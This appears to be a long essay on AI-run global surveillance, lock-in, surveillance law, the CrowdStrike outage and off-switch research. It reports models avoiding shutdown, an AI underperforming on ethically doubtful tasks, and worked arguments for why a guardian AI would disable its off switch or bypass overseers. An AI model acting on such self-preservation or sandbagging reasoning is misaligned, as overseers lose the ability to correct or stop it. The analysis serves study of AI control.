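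A mistake can become permanent too, even if nobody wants to keep it. For example, officials might ban all work on a family of viruses because they believe it would probably start a pandemic. If they are wrong, the ban also prevents the experiments that would correct them. Elections could remove a bad ruler, but they would not help much here, because voters would have no better evidence than the officials.

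### How monitoring closes the ways out

Opposition movements usually begin small. One that starts with 10 people and doubles every month has over 10,000 members after ten months. Police who notice it only then have to deal with a crowd, but a monitor that can detect a group of 40 will find it after two months. The monitor does not have to be accurate, because a ruler who cares little about false alarms can set a very low threshold and detain anyone who might be organising something, as the authorities in Xinjiang did. Many people will also keep quiet once they know they are being monitored, so critics may never find out how many others agree with them.

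Detection alone has not always saved a regime. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and nearly 190,000 informers in a country of 16 million people, and it knew a great deal about the protests of 1989. But when some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October, the police and soldiers waiting there did not fire, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later. With automated enforcement, a regime would no longer depend on police and soldiers being willing to fire.

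Rulers also die, and one who believes in the system can hand it to someone who doesn't. In a 2005 Econlib blog post, the economist Bryan Caplan treated succession as the key to how long a totalitarian regime lasts. He recounts in *What the Future Holds* (Bet On It) that the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, and that Deng Xiaoping let China resume a relatively normal life after Mao's.

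A monitoring system could help a ruler choose a successor more carefully, because it would have decades of each candidate's private conversations. Suppose a new leader takes over every 20 years, and each has a 30 per cent chance of being a reformer. The chance of five successions, or about a century, without a reformer is 17 per cent. If screening cut each leader's chance of being a reformer to 2 per cent, that figure would rise to 90 per cent. Screening might work less well than that, since ambitious people would learn to sound loyal even at home. The Soviet Communist Party had watched Mikhail Gorbachev for his whole career and still made him leader. An AI that governed indefinitely would not need a successor.

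Caplan also thought that free countries demoralise a regime's later leaders, who can see that people there live better. A world government would have no such rivals. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by such a government's policies could not "vote with their feet" by moving elsewhere. A monitor whose task included stopping unauthorised AI could also prevent anyone from building a system able to check its work or resist it.

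Finally, the operators could suppress research into the monitor's errors. They would have a defensible reason, because publishing those errors could help plotters. But the secrecy would also hide errors the public should know about, such as a rule that caught only home brewers, and a scientist who tried to prove such an error might look like someone probing the system for weaknesses.

### The arithmetic of persistence

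If an order has the same chance r of ending in reform each year, the chance that it lasts n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of reform | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Even chance of having ended after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | about 1 in 600 million | 34 years |
| 0.4% | 67% | 2% | 173 years |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 693 years |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 years |

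Suppose that the 2 per cent yearly chance of the order ending comes from five causes, each contributing 0.4 percentage points: revolt, refusal by officials, a reforming successor, the example of other countries, and the discovery that a policy was wrong. Blocking four of them would raise the chance of the order lasting a century from 13 to 67 per cent, but the fifth would still end most such orders within two centuries. To raise the chance of lasting a century to 90 per cent, the operators would also have to remove most of the risk from the fifth.

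These rates are invented, and real ones would change from year to year. Uncertainty about the rate also makes very long survival more likely than the average rate suggests. If an order is equally likely to have a 2 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance of ending each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about 18 per cent. Using the average rate of 1.05 per cent would give about 1 in 40,000. If the order had already lasted a century, there would be an 87 per cent chance that it had the lower rate, so its opponents would have less reason for hope as time went by.

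### Caplan's estimate

In his chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which he quoted in another post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5 per cent probability that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He admitted that this involved guesswork.

The figure assumes a regime far more durable than most in the past. Even if such a government were certain to emerge, a 5 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years would mean a yearly chance of collapse of about 0.3 per cent. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and Communist rule in Russia about 74. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by 80,000 Hours, says Caplan expects a future regime to last longer because it might have no free rivals and much better technology for watching people, shaping their behaviour and keeping their leaders alive. 80,000 Hours, which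 gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems, thinks the risk is much lower than 5 per cent.

There has never been a world government, so neither judgement can be based on a record of one. Caplan also made his long before AI could follow a conversation or do a day's skilled work unaided. AI's progress since then would be a reason to raise his estimate of what surveillance can do, but it isn't evidence about whether a world government will form. North Korea's regime has lasted 78 years and passed from father to son twice, despite having a rich democracy on its southern border, so a closed country may not need to abolish rival states if it can hide them from its people.

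Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the danger. He more pointedly warned people who worry about other catastrophes that exaggerated fear of them could become the excuse for a world government. A global monitor is the kind of project he had in mind, but his warning counts against one only if he can show that the particular fear behind it is exaggerated.

### "AGI and Lock-in"

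In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make much longer periods of lock-in possible. By AGI they mean AI that can do the relevant work at least as well as people. They argue that an institution built from AGI could pursue almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this is likely.

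Their argument has three main premises. The institution has to preserve a detailed record of its aims, have staff who will keep pursuing those aims competently, and be strong enough that no outside force can stop it.

Human institutions struggle to keep their original aims because the founders die and later generations read the founding documents differently. Digital records can last unchanged if an institution keeps many copies and regularly corrects errors. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution might also store AI systems that understand its aims in detail, or even working computer models of the founders' brains, and consult them when new questions come up.

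AI staff would not grow old and have to be replaced by strangers. If one began to drift from the original aims, the institution could restore an earlier version, and it could have several AIs check every important decision. As for outside threats, Finnveden and colleagues suppose that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. No rebel or rival could then defeat it, and it could prepare for natural disasters.

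The premise about storage is the most secure. If an institution kept ten copies of its aims, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being lost in a given year, and staff replaced lost copies annually, the chance of losing all ten in one year would be 1 in 10²⁰. The main danger is a single cause that destroys every copy at once. If a software fault had a one-in-a-million chance each year of corrupting them all, the chance of this happening at least once in a million years would be 63 per cent.

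The premise about loyal staff is much weaker. Nobody can yet reliably make an AI pursue the aims people give it, or confirm that it does. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work on tasks that raised ethical doubts, and METR did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misaligned models. An institution with decades to prepare might solve the problem. If it wrongly believed it had, the result could still be lock-in, but of aims that no person had chosen.

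Even a loyal AI would have to apply old aims to circumstances that the founders never imagined. Consulting a stored copy of a founder would only partly solve this, because the copy might change its mind after learning what had happened since. The institution could then accept the new opinion, which would change its aims, or reset the copy and ask again until it gave the old answer, which would discard whatever the copy had learned.

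The political premise looks distant too. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a test ban needed, and agreeing to give one institution permanent supremacy would be far harder. But one country with a large enough lead in AI might impose the institution on everyone else without their agreement.

An institution would need a yearly chance of failure of about 1 in 1.4 million to have an even chance of lasting a million years. By the rule of three, showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take more than four million years of failure-free operation, added up across identical institutions. The claim about millions of years therefore rests on reasoning about mechanisms, which an unforeseen problem could invalidate.

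Even an order that lasted only 300 years would rule about ten generations for their whole lives, and it would need neither perfect storage nor perfect loyalty. Bostrom notes that wider use of cryptography could make a singleton harder to form if the singleton depended on strong central control.

### Temporary surveillance powers

The closest evidence on how surveillance outlasts its original purpose comes from laws that were supposed to expire. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets American agencies collect the messages and calls of foreigners abroad, through American companies, without a court order for each person. Congress passed it in 2008 to write into law key parts of a George W. Bush-era programme, according to LEX 18's *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*. NEPM's *Why Congress is fighting over a central tool of American surveillance*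 (2026) reports that Congress has always attached an expiry date. Until 2026, Congress always voted to extend the law in time.

The uses of the power grew in the meantime. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) quotes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that opposes the present law, as saying that agencies have extended a temporary counterterrorism measure to drug enforcement, cybersecurity and domestic surveillance. Supporters confirm part of this. A former lawyer for the National Security Agency told Congress in January that the government credited Section 702 with disrupting terrorist attacks, tracing ingredients for fentanyl and responding to ransomware.

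The agencies also collect Americans' messages to foreigners under surveillance. LEX 18 reports that FBI analysts have improperly searched these messages for information about the 2020 racial justice protests and the January 2021 Capitol riot. An open letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* says the abuses also affected 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Officials say they have since reduced improper searches, and that requiring a warrant would be legally unnecessary and too cumbersome.

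Opinions of the law have tended to change with the presidency. Donald Trump denounced it before the last renewal, in 2024, and asked for an extension without changes in 2026. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman, voted for it in 2024 and then campaigned against it. Each had some reason for the change, but the pattern helps explain why reform is so hard. The people in charge of a surveillance system usually trust themselves to use it, and their opponents stop objecting once they take charge.

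Congress failed to renew Section 702 in 2026. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* recounts that the House of Representatives passed an extension to 2029 in April, but a motion to take it up failed in the Senate on 5 June, 47 to 52. Democrats had refused to support it after Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in national security, as acting director of national intelligence. The House then rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, and the law lapsed on 12 June. Shutt's *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves* reports that this was the first missed deadline in nearly two decades.

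The surveillance continued despite the lapse. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, explains that the law lets collection continue until the current approval runs out. Companies still have to hand over the data. The court last approved the programme in March 2026, so collection can continue until 17 March 2027. In November the new intelligence director, Jay Clayton, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected.

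By 4 December Congress had still not restored FISA Section 702. The government wants it back, and according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), the remaining dispute is over whether to attach it to the annual defence bill and whether to require a warrant for searching Americans' data. Campaigners object that attaching it to a bill Congress has to pass would prevent a separate vote on the warrant.

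This is far from lock-in. Opponents won a vote, the deadline forced a public argument, and the programme will have to stop in March if they keep winning. But by then the power will have continued for nine months after the law that created it expired.

A related dispute over FBI searches resembles, on a small scale, the lock-in of a mistake. The bureau's director says that over 99 per cent of its searches comply with the rules. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary, says that an unpublished court ruling faulted agencies for using filtering tools to look up Americans without logging the lookups as searches. If so, those lookups would be missing from the annual count and the audits, and the 99 per cent figure would cover only logged searches.

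France offers a closer parallel to AI monitoring. In 2015 its parliament let the intelligence services run algorithms over telecommunications data to look for signs of terrorism, as a trial due to end in 2018. Parliament extended the trial, made the power permanent in 2021, and in 2024 began another trial that let the services use the algorithms to look for foreign interference.

Other temporary powers have ended. The part of the USA PATRIOT Act once used to justify the mass collection of Americans' phone records expired in March 2020, and Congress has not revived it. Singapore stopped using TraceTogether in 2023 and deleted nearly all the data collected through it. Nobody has counted how many temporary surveillance powers end on time, and the ones that grew are better known, so these cases can't be used to estimate the yearly chance of reform. In all of them, courts and elections still worked,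 and the press could report the debate.

### The risk of too little control

Small yearly risks also compound in a world without global monitoring. If such a world had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying itself each year, it would have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century and a 37 per cent chance of surviving a millennium. Extinction would be the most complete form of lock-in, because nobody would be left to reform anything.

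Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis includes disasters from which civilisation could recover. He also defines a stricter version, in which the outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. In that version alone, the disaster would be as irreversible as lock-in. Which of the two is worse is partly a question of values. Caplan has suggested that endless totalitarianism might be worse than extinction.

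A disaster could also bring about the government that critics fear. Bostrom points out that the League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars. People who had just lost several cities would probably accept a monitoring system with fewer safeguards than they would in calmer times. That is a reason to design the safeguards early, though not necessarily to build the system.

Many critics think narrower measures would be enough. Bostrom himself lists several for biology, such as background checks in some laboratories, licences for amateur work, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. None of these could easily support a dictatorship. He says they give partial protection against a limited set of dangers, and they would not protect against a weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

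Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants researchers to map which technologies lead to which others, so that governments can identify the dangerous ones before anyone invents them. He compares this to the way a mechanic can repair a car without watching every part, because he knows how the parts fit together. He means the idea to add to Bostrom's proposals, but a good enough map would weaken the case for monitoring everyone.

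*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) gives an example of why such a map would be hard to draw. The example is an imaginary planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and deserts of magnesium dust, each grain sealed in a thin inert coating. Fire would be almost unknown there, and the idea of it would seem absurd. But once the inhabitants understood enough chemistry, any of them could start a fire that burned the dust in the carbon dioxide and spread until it had consumed everything in its path. The inhabitants could not put this danger on a map until they had discovered it, and by then the map would show people how to start the fire.

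That second problem has already arisen. Nielsen recalls an interview in which the weapons designer Ted Taylor described how simple a crude nuclear bomb could be, without giving the details. Another physicist read it and worked out the design. The scarcity of plutonium still kept the bomb out of reach, and targeted measures can keep obstacles of this sort in place.

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create some of the people it is meant to stop. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. If totalitarian rule drives people to want mass destruction, harsh monitoring would raise the base rate of plotters. The novel is not evidence for this, and Ćirković does not estimate the size of the effect. It would have to be large to matter by itself. If repression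 doubled the 8,000 plotters in the earlier example, a system that caught 99 per cent of them would miss 160 instead of 80, still far fewer than without monitoring.

### Sparrow's objection to a benevolent guardian

In all these arguments, lock-in is dangerous because the order might be bad. But the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would lose their freedom even under a guardian that always treated them well.

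He relies on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people affected, as they themselves judge them. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still dominated, because the master could start tomorrow. Laws do not dominate citizens who can contest them and, as a last resort, overthrow the government.

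Sparrow concludes that people ruled by a superintelligent AI would be well-kept pets even if it were kind, because it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it. He thinks a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone would not be enough, because domination depends on what the powerful can do, whatever they want. He also doubts that anyone could make it truly impossible for such a machine to act harmfully. He adds that permanently fixing the AI's motives would increase the risk that its idea of people's interests drifts away from their own, which is again the lock-in of values.

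Sparrow borrows Pettit's test of whether people can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. The home brewer would fail it if she praised the system whenever her tag could pick up her voice, even if she was never arrested and found every freedom officer polite.

Some philosophers would say that she has lost nothing as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Sparrow answers that this idea of liberty ignores what unequal power does to people, and many employees with an unpredictable boss would agree. His argument is harder to apply to a weaker monitor. If voters could really switch the system off, its power over them would not be arbitrary in Pettit's sense, even if they disliked it.

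The theory also gives some support to monitoring. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, anyone with a battery and two sheets of glass would have arbitrary power over everybody in the same city, which nobody could vote away. A republican would then have reason to accept a monitor that people could still overrule, but to refuse one they couldn't, even if it caught more plotters.

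## Updating, stopping and replacing the system

People can overrule a monitor only if they can change it or switch it off, and both are risky. Operators have to update the software as plotters change their methods. If they send a faulty update to every copy, all the copies may fail at once, a common-cause failure. Switching the system off leaves people without its protection, and they may have let their other defences decay.

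The hypothetical global system misses 80 of 8,000 plotters in a normal year. If the plots were spread evenly over the year and the system could catch each plotter on only one day, a one-day shutdown would let about 22 through. A week-long shutdown would let through about 153, nearly twice as many as the system normally misses in a year. Real plots take longer than a day to prepare, so the system might still catch many of these plotters after it restarted, but those who knew about a shutdown in advance could wait for it.

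### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a US security company, makes software called Falcon that watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the core of the Windows operating system, where it can observe almost everything the computer does. A fault there can also crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the outage to a detection template that listed 21 pieces of information when the code on customers' computers supplied only 20. The company added the template in February 2024 to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs exchange data. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the tests and the first four sets of detection rules accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it.

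On 19 July the company released two more sets of rules, one of which required a particular value for the 21st item. An automatic checker approved them because it was also built on the assumption that there would be 21. When Falcon looked for the missing value, it read past the end of its list and crashed Windows.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rules at 04:09 UTC and withdrew them at 05:27. In those 78 minutes, the update could reach any online Windows computer with a recent version of Falcon. CrowdStrike released new versions of the main software gradually, starting with its own staff, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither precaution applied to detection rules, which the company classed as data and sent out quickly to counter new threats. It trusted the new rules partly because the four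 earlier sets had worked, although none had used the 21st item.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the CrowdStrike update affected 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but many of the affected devices ran critical services. TechTarget reported that the outage halted airline services and disrupted government agencies. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 US hospitals, though more than half of those services were non-clinical or impossible to classify.

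CrowdStrike withdrew the rules after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received them but did not repair the others. TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply the fix to each machine by hand unless they could automate it. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that over 97 per cent of Falcon installations were back online on 24 July and about 99 per cent on 29 July, about ten days after the error.

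A similar failure happened 16 months later at Cloudflare, a company that protects websites and speeds up their traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explains that a change to a database's permissions doubled the size of a file used to detect automated visitors. The file was then sent automatically to every machine in the company's network, and customers' websites began showing error pages. Cloudflare estimates that about 20 per cent of websites use its services (Krebs on Security, 2025). In both cases, a harmful change to the information a detector used spread faster than anyone could check its effects.

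### What a staged release would catch

CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a small test group first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing at each step to check for problems. It also lets customers decide when and where to install them. If it had released the July 2024 update this way, with 1 per cent of the affected machines in the first group, and had stopped there, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The fault would have been hard to miss because it stopped the machines from working.

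An update to a global monitor could have a much less obvious fault. Suppose the operators first try it on 1 per cent of the world's population. That group would produce about 220 false alarms a day at the rates used earlier. If the update doubled the false-alarm rate, reviewers would get 440 a day and would probably notice within a day or two. If it doubled the miss rate instead, nobody would know that the number of missed plotters in the group had risen from 0.8 to 1.6 a year.

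Planted test cases can reveal some of these silent faults. If the miss rate doubled from 1% to 2%, the system would miss about 20 of 1,000 realistic test plots instead of 10. But testers would not find a fault that affected only a kind of plot they hadn't thought of, or one that appeared months after the release. A staged release also would not prevent harm from a bad rule that the software applies correctly.

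Testing an update in part of the world first leaves the rest on the old version until the test ends. A plotter who obtained the new version could work out which weakness it fixed, then exploit that weakness wherever the old version was still in use. Operators will therefore want a faster route for urgent updates. CrowdStrike used such a route for its detection rules, and that route failed. A safer one might let operators add cases to the human reviewers' queue, but not change the sensors or authorise an arrest.

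### The off-switch game

The operators also need an AI that will let them stop it. An AI with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows how an AI's uncertainty about what people want can reverse this incentive.

In the model, an AI tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act immediately and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person can let it go ahead or switch it off. The outcome has a value of zero if the AI is switched off.

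Imagine that a monitor proposes closing an airport because a passenger may be carrying a pathogen. It estimates a 60 per cent chance that the closure would do 10 units of good, and a 40 per cent chance that it would do 10 units of harm. If the person always makes the right decision, the expected values are:

Act immediately: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch itself off: 0

Propose and wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

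Waiting is best because the person blocks the closure only when it would do harm, so the AI can learn from the person's decision. If the switch were pressed at random, the AI could do at least as well by deciding for itself.

The advantage of waiting shrinks as the AI becomes more confident. If it is 99 per cent sure that the closure would do good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9. If the person also makes the wrong decision 5 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 9.4, so the AI does better by bypassing the switch. When the possible good and harm are equal, as here, the AI gains from waiting only if it is more likely than the person to be wrong.

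A system is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident system may bypass a person when it should wait. If the airport monitor's estimated chance of being right were 99 per cent when the true figure was 60 per cent, it would act without waiting and achieve an average of 2, whereas waiting for the same fallible person would have achieved 5.5.

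Making the AI doubt everything would not solve this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes an AI less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. A monitor that asked about every decision would also overwhelm its reviewers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any pattern of beliefs and human error, and finds that the AI's choice depends on just five statistics, which designers would still have to get right.

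### A guardian that counts its own absence as a risk

Stopping a whole guardian is different from blocking one action, because the guardian's absence may itself be dangerous. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that a guardian's rules do 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance that they do 10 units of harm. The guardian's own estimate also includes 15 units for disasters it would prevent by staying on, so it values continuing at 25 units if the rules are good and 5 if they are bad.

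Staying on regardless is then worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 5 = 17. If people would switch the guardian off whenever the rules were bad, leaving the switch alone is worth only 0.6 × 25 = 15. The guardian therefore does better by disabling the switch, even though it is as uncertain about its rules as before. It has no reason to learn from a shutdown order, because it estimates that staying on is better whether the rules are good or bad. An obligation to hand over power, like the one Goertzel gave his AI Nanny, could fail for the same reason if the guardian judged its successor less reliable.

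A good fallback changes the result. If human-run services could prevent two-thirds of those disasters, the loss from the guardian's absence would be 5 units instead of 15. Continuing would be worth 15 with good rules and −5 with bad ones, for an average of 7, while leaving the switch alone would be worth 9. The fallback would protect people during a shutdown and remove the guardian's reason to resist one. But this depends on the guardian correctly estimating how well people would manage without it, and a guardian that has never been off has little evidence of that.

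Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness. In their model, the AI can learn what people want only from how they use the switch. An AI with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what people want from those sources and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions on which the result depends. A monitor that records everybody's conversations would have many such sources.

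### Later work on when an AI would accept shutdown

A monitor will also have evidence that its overseers have not seen. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI with such evidence can do best by bypassing even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1 or 2 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the deletion program is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

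| Computer | Value of running the old program | Value of running the modern program |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should approve only on version 2, and the average value is 1. If the AI runs the old program without asking and asks only about the modern one, the average is 1.75, or 0.75 higher. If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, it could safely leave every decision to the person. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the person some extra information, or allowing limited communication, made the AI defer less often. A short summary on a reviewer's screen may therefore not be enough to restore the AI's incentive to wait.

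The original result can fail in other ways. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI designed to give extra weight to the worst outcome may rationally avoid information, because information can mislead. An AI may also misunderstand the person's answer. In the airport example, misreading one answer in 20 would have the same effect as the person's 5 per cent error rate. A monitor would also have to deal with forged shutdown orders.

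Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is more optimistic about the most dangerous cases. An order to stop is evidence that something is badly wrong, especially if people explain why, so an AI that cares about human welfare should reconsider. For the airport monitor that is 99 per cent confident, one stop order from a person who is right 95 per cent of the time raises the probability that the closure is harmful from 1 to 16 per cent under Bayes' rule. A second order from an equally reliable and independent person raises it to 78 per cent, and the monitor should then stop. If the second person only copied the first, the probability would stay at 16 per cent.

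Thorstad also reviews an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models solved a series of maths problems. Partway through, the models were told that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Even when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else, Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 2 per cent of trials.

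The experiment endangered no one, and the models were finishing a task they had been given. Thorstad notes that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three models by explaining how to carry out the shutdown. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the percentages are out of date, but they are still a good reason to make a monitor's stop command unambiguous and to test it after every update.

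Some researchers want a design that does not depend on the AI's uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result assumes an AI that already tries to serve people, which nobody knows how to guarantee. It proposes a change that could make any goal compatible with shutdown. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), the AI values a working off switch separately from its task. Another approach trains an AI to be neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad warns that this reduces performance, because such an AI passes up benefits that would take longer to achieve. For example, a neutral monitor might accept being switched off but also do nothing about its failing power supply.

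Whatever the AI's incentives, engineers can put the off switch where the AI can't access it, for example by giving people physical control of the electricity. Critch and Krueger warn in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that cutting the power might not stop a system that had already started running copies of itself elsewhere.

### Sharing the power to stop

Somebody also has to decide when to use the switch. Critch and Krueger mention two extremes, one where any single overseer can stop a system and one where all of them must agree. Most boards would choose something in between.

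Suppose nine parties, such as governments or courts, share control of the switch. Each has an independent 20 per cent chance of being captured by people who want to misuse it, and captured parties act together. If the agreement of any k parties is enough to stop the system, the captured parties can stop it wrongfully when there are at least k of them, and can block a needed stop when fewer than k honest parties remain.

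| Parties needed to stop the system | Wrongful stop possible | Needed stop blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 0.00005% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 2% | 2% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% |

Five is the best number if the two mistakes are equally bad and the two situations arise equally often. If blocking a needed stop were a hundred times as bad, three would be better. A monitor that can arrest people but has a good fallback should therefore be easy to stop. The case for a high number is stronger when the monitor is the only defence against a terrible weapon, at least until somebody builds a fallback.

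The board could also require more parties to extend a pause than to start one. For example, any three parties might be able to order a 48-hour pause, but extending it would require five. Three captured parties could then interrupt monitoring for two days but not shut it down permanently, provided that the rules prevented them from ordering one pause after another.

The parties, like the keyholders, may not be independent. A 5 per cent chance that one government gained control of all nine would raise both risks under the rule of five from 2 to about 7 per cent. The rule is also useless if the honest parties do not know that the system has gone wrong. Critch and Krueger add that an overseer could threaten a shutdown to extort concessions, and suggest that access to the switch should probably be revocable. But whoever could revoke access would have power over the other parties, so the decision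 to revoke it needs a shared rule too.

### Expiry unless renewed

Under an expiry rule, the system shuts down on a fixed date unless the nine parties agree to keep it running. This protects against neglect and against a minority that blocks every attempt to stop a bad system.

An expiry date also gives opponents regular chances to end a good system. If five parties had to approve a renewal each year, there would be about a 2 per cent chance each time that captured parties could block it. Over 20 years, the chance of at least one blocked renewal would be about a third, if the captures were independent from year to year. Different regions could have different expiry dates, so that one failed vote would not switch off the system worldwide.

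A monitoring system may keep running after its legal authority expires, as American surveillance did after Section 702 lapsed. To prevent this, the system's sensors could require a new digital key each year, which five of the nine parties would have to issue together. Without the key, operators who ignored the vote would receive no data. But a technical failure in issuing the keys could cause the sudden shutdown that everybody wanted to avoid.

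An expiry date does not prevent harm before that date. A government that captured the system in January could arrest its opponents long before a renewal vote in December. Expiry also does not protect against harm if the parties renew out of habit or fear, or because the monitor's operators have compromising recordings of them.

### Authority granted in stages

A new monitoring system could begin by giving advice that officials need not follow. If it did well, it might be allowed to hold orders for synthetic DNA for a day, and later to send an inspector. It would gain each new power only if it had used the previous one well, and a serious error would automatically return it to an earlier stage. This would limit the harm from faults that appear early.

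Success at one stage is limited evidence about the next. If a monitor made 1,000 decisions without a serious error, the upper bound on its rate of serious errors would be about 0.3 per cent by the rule of three. At that rate, a later stage with a million decisions could contain 3,000 serious errors. The later decisions would also be of a different kind, and a system's record on holding parcels reveals little about whether it can be trusted to close an airport.

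A staged rollout cannot expose an AI that behaves well only until it has enough power to misbehave, or a rule that does harm only at a large scale. People would also be under pressure to skip stages in an emergency, when they would have the least time to find mistakes. The parties could reduce that risk by making emergency powers expire within days and not counting their use as a successful trial.

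### Rehearsed shutdowns and human-run services

Critch and Krueger treat a safe shutdown as a kind of handoff. Switching off a self-driving car on a motorway is dangerous, so the car has to pass control to a driver first. A monitoring system would likewise have to pass its urgent cases to people who could continue with them. Handing over to a group is harder than to one driver, because the group's members also have to coordinate. *Corrigibility Transformation* cites Carey and Everitt, who make harmless shutdown one requirement for an AI that people can safely correct.

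People could not take over all of the monitor's work. If one person could watch 100 feeds at once, watching everyone in the world in three eight-hour shifts would require 240 million people. In a much narrower, more realistic fallback, inspectors would visit the most dangerous laboratories, DNA companies would compare orders with lists of known pathogens, and police would follow up tips. Governments would have to keep paying and training these people while the monitor was working, when the spending might look wasteful.

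The fallback might also have to last for weeks. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that a hospital forced onto its backup procedures by a cyberattack stays on them for more than 24 days on average, at a cost of about US$10 million. Under the earlier assumption, about 530 of the 8,000 plotters would be active in 24 days. A fallback that caught half of them would miss about 260, more than three times as many as the monitor misses in a normal year.

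Rehearsals would show how good the fallback was. The operators could switch off the monitor for 1 per cent of the population for a day, without public notice, and see how many planted plots the human services found. On average, only about 0.2 real plotters would be active in that group. The operators could also check that the switch worked, the human services received the right files and the system restarted properly.

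A small shutdown rehearsal may make a full shutdown look easier than it is, because staff can get help from regions where the monitor is still running. An AI that recognised a rehearsal might also cooperate only because it expected to be restarted. In a war or an epidemic, the people who did well in the rehearsals might be ill, cut off or busy.

Critch and Krueger see the danger of an abused switch as a general argument against building any AI system whose surprise shutdown would cause widespread harm. The nine parties can apply this argument by rehearsing shutdowns. If the human services in one region cannot cope without the monitor for a day, the parties should not extend its authority until those services can.

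### Replacing the monitor

Operators will eventually need to replace the monitor. The safest method is to run the new system alongside the old one for a time and send its flags only to testers. The testers can study every case on which the two systems disagree, and the operators can then transfer authority one region at a time. The old system would stay in reserve in case the new one failed.

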